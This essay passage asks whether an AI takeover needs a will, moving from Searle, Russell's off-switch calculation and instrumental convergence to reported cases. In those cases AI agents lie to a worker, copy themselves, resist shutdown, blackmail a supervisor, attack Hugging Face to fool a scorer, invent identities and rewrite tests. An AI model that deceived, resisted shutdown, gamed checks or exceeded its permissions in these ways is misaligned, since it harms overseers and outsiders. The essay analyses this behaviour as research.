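A month after Searle's review, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress in deep learning with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Deep learning could teach a machine to recognise pictures of cats, but it gave the machine no intentions or overarching goals. A malevolent AI would need intentions and goals, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and hands or other tools to outmanoeuvre them.

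Brooks meant something different by volition than Searle did. He suggested that the robot with the most volition might be the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and circles a dirty patch until it detects the sound of less dirt in its suction system. Most other robots repeated the same movements all day or had a human operator who supplied the volition from second to second. Brooks was judging volition by performance, so a machine could have more or less of it. Searle would say that a Roomba has none and that a better program could not give it any. Brooks was only forecasting that machines would have very little for a long time.

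Some of his forecast now looks wrong. He wrote that deep learning didn't help a machine know that cats and dogs are more like each other than like salamanders, but any current language model can explain why they are. He also expected that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. His point about dexterous hands has held up better, though not every AI system would need hands.

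Brooks cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else. Sotala replied that the study was a reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction, including the prediction that such AI is too far off to worry about.

### Bostrom and Russell on danger without malice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to both men. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* points out that Bostrom defined superintelligence in a way that was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, Bostrom disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality, but added that the question seemed irrelevant to his book. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

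Bostrom was worried about instrumental goals. A superintelligent system with the final goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as possible would have nothing against people. But it could calculate more decimals with more computers, and people might switch it off or want the computers for something else. Gathering resources and removing threats would therefore serve its goal. Bostrom called such instrumental goals "convergent" because they are useful for many different final goals.

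The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Brooks in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that the main concern was the ability to make "high-quality decisions", not "spooky emergent consciousness". He meant decisions whose expected results score well on the objective people gave the machine. A machine can make excellent decisions in this sense and still do great harm if the objective leaves something out.

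Suppose a program plans a city's buses and its only objective is to shorten the average passenger's journey. Drivers' breaks don't count in the score, and shorter breaks mean more buses on the road, so the program eliminates them without any ill will toward the drivers. A more capable program would find more ways like this to shorten journeys, including some that its designers hadn't thought to forbid.

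Software can do serious damage without wanting anything. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the firm $440 million. This was nothing like a takeover, however, because the software did nothing to stop people from switching it off.

### Predicting and steering the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's side of the debate today, give the same reply about intuition as about the will. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On the book's companion website, *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* holds that what matters is whether machines become able "to predict and steer the world". A system predicts by working out what would follow from each action it could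 take, and steers by picking the actions that lead to a particular outcome.

Neither intuition nor volition has to work in a machine the way it does in people. Deep Blue found winning chess moves by a method very different from Kasparov's. A program could learn which fraudulent messages persuade people to send money by testing thousands of versions, without knowing how it feels to be frightened or lonely.

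This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines must share our inner life to defeat us, but it doesn't show that machines will steer towards anything terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that separately, claiming that training will produce systems that pursue difficult goals neither developers nor users intended. Someone could agree with them about consciousness but doubt that claim.

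### Häggström's z-desires

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the Chinese room argument, but in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* he accepts it for the sake of discussion and asks whether Searle's conclusion about takeover follows. He starts from Searle's admission that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

A woman who supports Manchester United believes that her team will win the league next year, and she wants it to. If Searle is right, such a duplicate of her believes and wants nothing. But to behave as she does, it must contain structures that affect its behavior the way her beliefs and desires affect hers. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, where the "z" stands for "zombie", the philosopher's term for a being that acts like a conscious person but has no experience. People can form new desires,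 including a desire to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate must be able to form the corresponding z-desire.

Nobody has built such a duplicate, so Häggström adds an example from chess. A chess program plays many games against itself and adjusts the values it gives to different features of a position. Without any programmer telling it to, it may come to give a high value to having both rooks on the same column when the pawns stand in a certain way, and then move its rooks there whenever it can. Searle could say that the program only z-wants its rooks on that column, but its opponent would face the same threat whether or not the program really wants them there.

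Häggström then considers Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. He asks why this machine couldn't form a z-desire to remove the people in its way if a chess program can form a z-desire about rooks without supervision.

The argument succeeds against Searle because the danger remains even if everything he claimed about consciousness is true. Searle could insist that a catastrophe caused by z-desires would be more like a runaway train than an uprising, but this would change only what we call it. Unlike a runaway train, a system with z-desires might also change its route when people try to block it.

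But the chess example shows less than Häggström suggests. The program's z-desire is about rooks on a board, and the program can only choose legal moves. A z-desire about humanity requires a system that can make predictions about the world outside the game and act in it.

### The robot and the coffee

In Scientific American, Russell gives an example of such a z-desire arising from an ordinary task. He imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. Russell says this incentive follows logically from having a purpose, so no one has to build it in as an instinct.

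We can write this reasoning as a calculation, using invented numbers. The robot gains 1 point if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first. It can prevent this by disabling the switch, but it loses 0.02 points for the time that takes.

- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90.
- Disabling the switch is worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

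A program that picks the larger number will disable the switch. The sum includes a reward, a probability and a loss, but no fear of death or love of power, so the result would be the same whether or not the robot felt anything.

The robot may also do better by leaving the switch alone. If *p* is the chance that somebody switches the robot off and *c* is the utility it loses by preventing this, disabling the switch is better only when 1 − *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *c* is less than *p*. Here *p* is 0.10, so the robot should leave the switch alone if disabling it would lose more than 0.10.

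*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 public exchange in which Russell defended a harsher version, where the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot would press the button however small the chance of interference, with "No hatred, no desire for power". This holds if pressing the button has no downside for the robot.

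The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people would be a poor way for a robot to make sure of a cup of coffee, because they would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In terms of the sum, he was saying that *c* is usually much larger than *p*. Russell answered that he had only described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it.

Zador is probably right about today's machines. But more capable machines would find it easier to resist people, especially if they could easily deceive or outmanoeuvre them. The difficulty of resisting is therefore least likely to protect people from the most capable systems. A machine also has more to gain from resisting when its task is worth more. If the task were worth 100 points instead of 1, the robot would gain by disabling the switch as long as doing so lost it fewer than 10 points.

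### Changing the sum

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued in the same debate that designers could simply add safeguards to the objective. For example, they could cancel the robot's reward whenever it resists being switched off. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one.

Russell proposes a different remedy in his lecture slides. The robot should aim to satisfy people's preferences while being uncertain what they are, and treat what people do as evidence of them. Suppose it believes that people would switch it off only if it was about to do something worth −4 points to them, such as scalding a child. Disabling the switch would then be worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × (−4) − 0.02 = 0.48, because the robot would go ahead even when it should have stopped.

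| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling costs 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disable |
| Disabling costs 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither |
| Disabling costs 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Leave |
| Disabling costs 0.02 and cancels the reward | 0.90 | −0.02 | Leave |
| Disabling costs 0.02, but people would stop only a harmful delivery | 0.90 | 0.48 | Leave |

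Both remedies work in the calculation but have gaps in practice. A robot that loses its reward for touching the switch might instead send the person in charge of the switch on an errand. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, said there were too many such exceptions for designers to write them all into an objective. Russell's remedy depends on the robot believing that people have good reasons for stopping it. If it came to believe that they usually switched it off by accident, it would again have a reason to disable the switch.

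LeCun and Russell also disagreed about whether people would choose sensible objectives. LeCun said that people correct an objective once they see its problems, as Facebook had done several years earlier when it stopped trying to maximise clicks. Russell said this proved his own point, since a company full of capable people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both have a point, but Facebook could correct the mistake because its system did nothing to prevent the change, while the machine in the coffee example might act to prevent one.

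Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, says the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best option, or that a machine learns to seek it. The coffee sum shows that a machine could have a reason to resist people without having a will in Searle's sense, but it doesn't show how often real machines will have such a reason or act on it.

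### Melanie Mitchell on how people fetch coffee

The coffee robot compares its options and always takes the one with the highest score. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that intelligent agents work like this. The Quanta Magazine essay on scary AI stories reports her reply to Hinton's argument that an intelligent agent will realise it must survive to achieve its goals. She said that if you ask someone to get you a coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument rests on an assumption about intelligence that isn't really correct.

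Mitchell is right about people, but their behavior has two possible explanations. One is that people make much the same comparison as the robot and reach a different result. A woman fetching coffee also cares about her friends, her time and staying out of prison, so seizing a café would be far worse for her than missing a coffee. She does take easy precautions, such as checking that the café is open. If this explanation is right, Mitchell's example is consistent with the robot's comparison, and a machine with fewer competing goals might behave quite differently.

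The other explanation is that people don't maximise anything and stop when a plan seems good enough. A robot that accepted any plan worth at least 0.85 would have no reason to prefer disabling its switch, because leaving the switch alone is already worth 0.90. A system can be intelligent without pursuing the last few hundredths of a point. Language models learn from text by people who mostly stop at good enough, and they may have learned to do the same. If so, the danger would come mainly from further training that rewards a model for getting the highest possible score.

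Mitchell also cites the writer Ted Chiang, who noticed that large corporations really do pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. She thinks people base their fantasies about AI on them. But a corporation has no feelings of its own, so the comparison also suggests that pursuing a single goal doesn't require feelings. The comparison is imperfect for both sides, because a corporation acts through people who have wills and can refuse.

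She says that giving AI agents access to a bank account could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

### Drives that evolution supplied

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people who fear AI have confused intelligence with ambition. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he defines intelligence as finding new ways to reach a goal and adds that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes the behaviour of history's many despots to natural selection, which shaped human brains, and engineers don't have to copy those brains.

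This is a strong objection to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine will want to dominate. It is weaker against Bostrom, who agrees that intelligence and final goals can come in any combination. He argues that machines may seek power as a means to other goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi doesn't have to enjoy power to seek it, just as someone who hates driving may get a licence because she needs one for work.

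The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes the objection further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that the word "goal" has two meanings. An animal's goals are drives that stay with it from one situation to the next, including a deep impulse to stay alive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. He thinks stories about AI takeover depend on treating a program's goals as if they were an animal's.

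In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, Boudry notes that a chess program can't deliver checkmate if somebody unplugs it, yet none resists being unplugged, even when it is one move from winning.

However, a chess program represents only the board and can only move pieces, so it has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it. According to *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Russell's argument applies only to an agent that understands its situation well enough to see that being switched off would stop it from getting the coffee. The chess program doesn't meet that condition, so Russell would also predict that it won't resist. A much better test is an AI agent that can read messages about its own replacement and run commands on the computer that hosts it.

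Boudry also says that we should give AI systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always accepts new instructions. This is good advice, but training doesn't always produce the goal designers intended, as the agent that ran past the coin showed.

Of his arguments, the one about time limits matters most for takeover. As LeCun also pointed out, a robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. It might do serious harm while fetching the coffee, but it would have no reason to hold on to power afterwards. An AI system would need a lasting goal to have a reason to keep control of humanity's future. Companies have reasons to give agents such goals, because running a business or defending a network is never finished. A slow takeover might happen even without lasting goals, if people could no longer manage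 without the many agents doing short tasks for them.

Boudry believes that lasting drives could arise if AI systems copied themselves and competed without human supervision, since this would be natural selection. He says that for now people choose which systems to keep, as breeders do with dogs. He remarks that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

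Boudry accepts that a virus, which has no will, can kill people on a huge scale, but a virus can't govern anyone. People trying to regain control will change their methods, and whatever holds control has to respond. Viruses respond only through mutation and selection over many generations. A machine that noticed a threat to its plan and chose another plan within minutes would be doing some of what Haggard and List mean by volition.

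### Whether real wanting makes a difference

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of the will too quickly. In November 2026, he wrote in The Hinternet that people who fear AI had been making something close to a "motte-and-bailey" retreat, in which someone makes a bold claim and falls back on a safer one when challenged. He says they used to predict that machines would develop malign intentions, and now insist that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win "between you and your dictionary". Smith-Ruiu replies that it "matters predictively" whether AI is conscious and whether it wants things, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines wake up.

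The charge that this position is a recent retreat is doubtful, since Bostrom and Russell were already setting consciousness aside in 2014. The claim about prediction is more interesting because, if it is correct, Häggström's "z" might make a difference after all.

One argument for the claim compares an agent that has a goal with one that is playing a part. Boudry describes language models as continuing whatever story they are placed in. Suppose a model acts as if it wants to survive because its instructions read like the opening of a thriller. With duller instructions, it may stop acting that way, whereas an agent that really had the goal would keep pursuing it in both cases. The two might behave identically in a test and very differently afterwards, so the difference between them is more than a matter of vocabulary.

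But this is a difference in how stable the goal is and what produces it, and researchers can investigate both without knowing whether the agent is conscious. Häggström could say that one agent has a lasting z-desire and the other has a brief one. MIRI similarly argues that we can predict what a bear will do, and take precautions, without knowing whether it is conscious.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) gives a different reason to think that consciousness matters, and argues for building AI that is provably not conscious. It describes a hypothetical AI that regards itself as a "utility monster", a being that would gain so much more from resources than anyone else that giving it everything would maximise total welfare. If it was trying to do the right thing, such an AI might favour AI over people in all circumstances, even if that meant killing everyone.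 It wouldn't draw that conclusion if it had good reason to believe it wasn't conscious.

If this is right, views about consciousness could affect whether AI is dangerous. In this example, however, the AI reaches its conclusion because it believes it is conscious, and it would do so even if that belief were false. A conscious AI that lacked the belief would not reach the same conclusion.

Smith-Ruiu's case would be much stronger if a takeover required some ability that depends on consciousness, such as making long-term plans or understanding other minds. A machine without consciousness would then visibly fail at those tasks. MIRI accepts that nobody can rule out such a dependence, because nobody knows what consciousness does for people.

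### What a takeover would need

The claim that a takeover requires a will can mean two things. One is that it requires a will in kind, with real consciousness or intrinsic intentionality. The view that machines lack such a will is defensible. Searle, Keshet and Jaeger give serious reasons for it, and nobody has refuted all of them. But the coffee robot and Häggström's duplicate are strong reasons to doubt that a takeover needs one. A sceptic who disagrees has to name something that a real desire can do and a z-desire can't.

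If "will" means volition in performance, a takeover almost certainly requires it, at least when people resist. An AI system that seized power would have to keep the same goal for weeks or months, choose between plans, hold back when acting would expose it, and try something else when people blocked it. These correspond closely to Haggard's what, when and whether decisions. A slow takeover would require less of any single system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which defines agency without reference to consciousness, notes that even a system of limited ability can have large effects if it is widely used or has a critical role.

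In this second sense, though, no argument about consciousness, life or the soul can establish that machines lack a will. Researchers have to observe an AI system to find out whether it keeps a goal when nobody is watching, or works around an obstacle that people have put in its way.

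## What AI agents have done without being told to

Some of the observations already exist. In tests and in a few real incidents, AI agents have lied, resisted being switched off or broken into computer systems although nobody asked them to. Three questions help in judging what such a case reveals about a machine's will:

- Who supplied the goal? If researchers told an agent to succeed at any cost, they are partly responsible for its ruthlessness.
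- Does the behaviour persist when the instructions are clear? An agent that stops once somebody states the rule plainly may only have misunderstood.
- Does it appear across different settings? A lasting goal should affect what an agent does in many situations, not only in one carefully built scenario.

Most of the cases can also be read in two ways. The agent may have pursued a goal further than anyone had authorised, or it may have continued a pattern from its training text, which includes many stories about scheming machines and human criminals. The agent could do harm either way, but the two readings lead to different expectations about what it will do next.

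### GPT-4's lie and the chatbot that copied itself

Two widely publicized cases have been presented as signs that machines have a will. Amanda Gefter looked up the transcripts for her Quanta Magazine essay on scary AI stories.

Harari tells a story about GPT-4, which claimed poor eyesight when a hired worker asked whether it was a robot. *The TaskRabbit example*, from the Alignment Research Center, is a partly redacted transcript of the test behind the story. The worker opened an account for the model with a service that solves visual puzzles, but the model met another puzzle when it tried to log in. It proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this idea with a reminder that the worker could solve puzzles. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model first wrote in its planning notes that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an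 excuse. The worker accepted the excuse and sent another answer, but the puzzle had expired by then, and the researcher ended the test.

The notes show that the model planned the lie, although the false name in the researchers' instructions already pointed towards concealment. The Center withheld the exact wording of its opening prompt, and a single run can't show whether the model would have lied if told to be honest. The model may have lied to get the puzzle solved, or it may have been continuing a familiar kind of conversation. A test in which the worker said he was happy to work for robots would help to distinguish these explanations. The model would then have had no reason to lie to get the puzzle solved, but it might still have claimed poor eyesight if it was continuing a familiar kind of conversation.

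The other case comes from Hinton. In a lecture in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server, and he concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. Gefter compared his story with transcripts from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. In Apollo's 2024 test, researchers told the model to promote renewable energy, to do so "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They also planted an email explaining that the company was abandoning renewable energy and replacing the model, and the material spelled out how the model might copy itself. (Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so he may have had a different test in mind.)

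The model copied itself to reach a goal that people had given it in the strongest possible terms. Apollo also tried milder wording and reported that models still schemed in rare cases when given a goal without being told to put it above everything else. The extreme instruction seems to explain most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

Apollo's scenario could be changed to distinguish several explanations. If the email said that the replacement would promote renewable energy more effectively, a model pursuing its assigned goal should let the replacement go ahead. A model that valued its own survival should still copy itself. A model acting out a thriller should respond mainly to how dramatic the email sounded.

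### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether thirteen leading models would resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) calls this the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. The models worked through a list of maths problems, with no invented company or planted email, and ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

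Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. When Palisade added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, it resisted in 67 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

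| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown warning appeared | 84% |
| That complying mattered more than the maths | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted any action except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, so the 7 per cent does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in all the other runs. Often it just tried to save its work or submit it early. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that Gemini had two conflicting instructions and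 no clear indication of which took priority. Their clearer wording also produced full compliance from o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

An agent that completes 1,000 test runs without failing may still fail on rare occasions. If its true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 runs, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. At that rate, an agent that ran a million times a day could fail about 3,000 of those runs.

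These results fit Russell's coffee robot better than they fit a drive to survive. The robot has a reason to protect its off switch only until it has delivered the coffee, and Gemini always accepted shutdown after submitting its answers. Palisade's researchers agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of what they saw, and say they never claimed the models wanted to live.

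Critics commenting on the Google DeepMind post replied that a drive to complete tasks was what had worried them all along. They argued that a clear instruction can prevent one harmful shortcut, but nobody can list every shortcut in advance. One of the researchers distinguished between an agent that resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and one that training has made resistant to shutdown in general. He thought the experiment was evidence only of the first kind of resistance, which seems right. The critics are also right that this kind could become dangerous if an agent had a task that never ended.

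The threat of replacement was a limited test because the researchers added it only after telling Gemini that shutdown took priority. A model should resist harder when it faces deletion if it has a survival drive or if it imitates stories about robots that fear death, but the instruction to prioritize shutdown may have hidden either effect. Adding the threat to the original, unclear instructions would be more informative. Researchers could also vary how many problems remained, since a model that resists in order to finish should resist less when it has little left to do.

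Thorstad points out that nothing harmful would have happened in Palisade's test if a model kept working, so the test doesn't show that models would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe. He also notes that most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4.

### Blackmail and the lesson of the talking apes

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, describes a test in which an AI agent managed a fictional company's email. The agent learned that a supervisor was going to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4 threatened in 96 per cent of runs to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies and found that a threat of replacement, or a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans, could be enough on its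 own to produce harmful behaviour.

Clear instructions helped less than they had with Gemini. When the researchers told Claude not to use personal information as leverage, among other prohibitions, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Claude blackmailed someone in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the idea that it was knowingly playing a villain. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which view Claude took in each run, so something else about the runs may explain the difference.

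Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute thought that such studies were repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when people tried to teach language to apes (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*). A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and the videos showed that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

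The researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had not compared them with what chance or prompting would produce. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, along with unclear theories and wording that implies the models have minds. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and then reported that models could hide their abilities. The result could equally show that models follow instructions. In another, o3 tried to alter the position on the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating but object that the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

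Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a capability, what a model can do, from a propensity, what it tends to do. The blackmail study shows that models are capable of blackmail, but it gives little evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use, because the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the agent under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running a test with the same structure but a harmless story. A model might be instructed to recommend one dessert and then learn that another was better. If it wavered between desserts as often as it wavered between obeying and resisting shutdown, the resistance would not be evidence of a special concern for survival.

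They also compare a language model to an actor, whose betraying friends on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home. This is a good reason to test models in many settings. But the comparison fails when an agent has real tools, because its commands, unlike an actor's actions on stage, have real effects even if it is playing a part.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test that was not designed to find out whether agents would misbehave. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined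 an attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another.

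In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass. METR came to a somewhat different conclusion in August. The agents had already worked out how to get the secret codes by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any code obtained that way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have handed in their codes days earlier and passed.

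The attack therefore makes sense only if we assume that the agents wanted to pass and had a false belief about the scorer, since the way it actually worked can't explain why hundreds of them tried to deceive it. List asks for this kind of evidence when he treats a system as an intentional agent. It doesn't settle whether the agents' states meant anything to them, and Keshet would deny that they did.

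OpenAI gave the agents their original goal of passing the test, but nobody told them to deceive the scorer or attack another company. The instructions were explicit that only the specified weakness counted. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Nearly all the agents ran the same model, so these differences came from what each had read and written so far, or from chance in sampling.

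In Haggard's terms, the agents decided what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. But one agent dropped its objection because of a single message from a stranger, so its will was not very firm. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the test, because the results would help others to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, or with the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. The agents may have been copying people. In April, Fortune (2026) described research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned the human tendency to protect others from the text they were trained on. OpenAI's explanation for the cooperation in July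 is that it had trained models to work together on some tasks, and the habit spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing two models that had learned from the same text, only one of which had also trained in teams. If both cooperated without permission equally often, the text would be the more likely cause.

### Hacker stories and rewarded habits

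A sceptical columnist at TechCentral.ie called the attack "a simulation of thought copying hacker games". The agents' notes give this some support, because they are full of capital letters and exclamation marks ("BOOM!", "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!"), much like the dialogue in a film about hackers.

The attack itself is harder to explain as copying, because the agents used security flaws that nobody had reported. They also changed their plans in response to results. One of the main organising agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, and METR found that the agent seemed to lose interest when others reported no connection. Pursuing a goal would explain this better than following a script, but the agent may have run out of time, because the record of its work ends soon afterwards.

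The two readings also leave out the effect of training, for which there is direct evidence. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly cheated by looking for hidden files and probing the systems around them. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which is how a trick that first came from text can become a persistent habit. A useful comparison would be to give the same impossible tasks to a copy of the model from before that training. If it attacked outside systems just as readily, the training would matter less than OpenAI thinks.

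Another good test would be to tell agents, truthfully, that the scorer never reads their records. Agents that wanted to pass should then hand in the code and stop, while agents acting out a story about hackers, or following a habit of probing, might carry on. OpenAI now intends to reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible, and it could also check whether the attacks then stop.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it. OpenAI found that the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that the model did not have a fixed goal of breaking into things. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The company's summary also doesn't give the rates themselves, so readers can't judge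 how many attempts remained.

METR's conclusions about motive are tentative. Its investigators had about 1,300 very long records and relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators were also not asked to study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and the training that led to them.

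One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". The agents were trying to get a passing score, which nobody outside the test would care about, not to take over. But they kept at it for days, divided up the work and tried to falsify records of what they had done, none of which would have required a conscious wish for power.

### False identities in a British government test

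Between 25 and 28 July, agents working on two of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) security challenges acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents tried to get harmful code into a publicly shared software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no resulting harm.

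This happened in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Those totals show that Mythos 5 was more inclined to act this way only if both models had similar numbers of runs and similar tasks.

The institute told the agents to solve the challenge, and the agents chose to involve outsiders. It is less clear than in OpenAI's case whether they went against their instructions. According to Out-Law, the institute listed five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. A person in the same position would probably have known not to invent colleagues to deceive a stranger, but an agent can fail to apply an unstated rule without deciding to break it.

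Inventing supporters to win an argument is also a common trick, and the models' training data must have included many examples of it. The idea may well have come from there, but that doesn't explain why an agent would use the trick just when it needed a maintainer's approval to reach a solution. If the agents were pursuing the solution, they should not invent false identities when the maintainer approves the code straight away, and they should try something else when the project doesn't accept outside contributions at all. Agents repeating a familiar pattern should be less sensitive to such changes.

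The institute could make these changes in a simulated internet, where no real maintainer would be at risk, and give half of the agents a clear rule against deceiving or attacking outsiders. If the agents with the rule invented identities as often as those without it, unclear instructions would no longer be a plausible explanation for this behavior.

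## What each view predicts about AI behaviour

If an agent lies to finish a task, someone who thinks machines have no will can call the lie a malfunction. If it then stops when told to, someone who thinks it has a will can say it wanted to obey. Such explanations are easy to make up afterwards, so both sides need to say in advance what an agent will do.

### Three ways to predict one decision

A company gives an AI agent a program that fails one of its automatic tests, and tells the agent to make the test pass. The agent can repair the program, which is hard, or rewrite the test so that the broken program passes, which takes a minute. Each of Dennett's three stances gives a way to predict the agent's choice.

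An engineer who starts from the mechanism could compute the probability of every possible next token from the model's parameters and the exact text of its input. But that amounts to running the agent, and she can't do it in advance because the input will include error messages that don't exist yet. She might do better by finding a pattern in the network's activity that usually comes before cheating, though she could use it to predict only the type of cheating she had studied.

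She could also base her prediction on the design. The developers wanted a good programmer, and good programmers repair the program. This method is quick and usually right, but it fails when training has reinforced something the developers didn't intend, which can easily happen if the scorer checked only whether tests passed.

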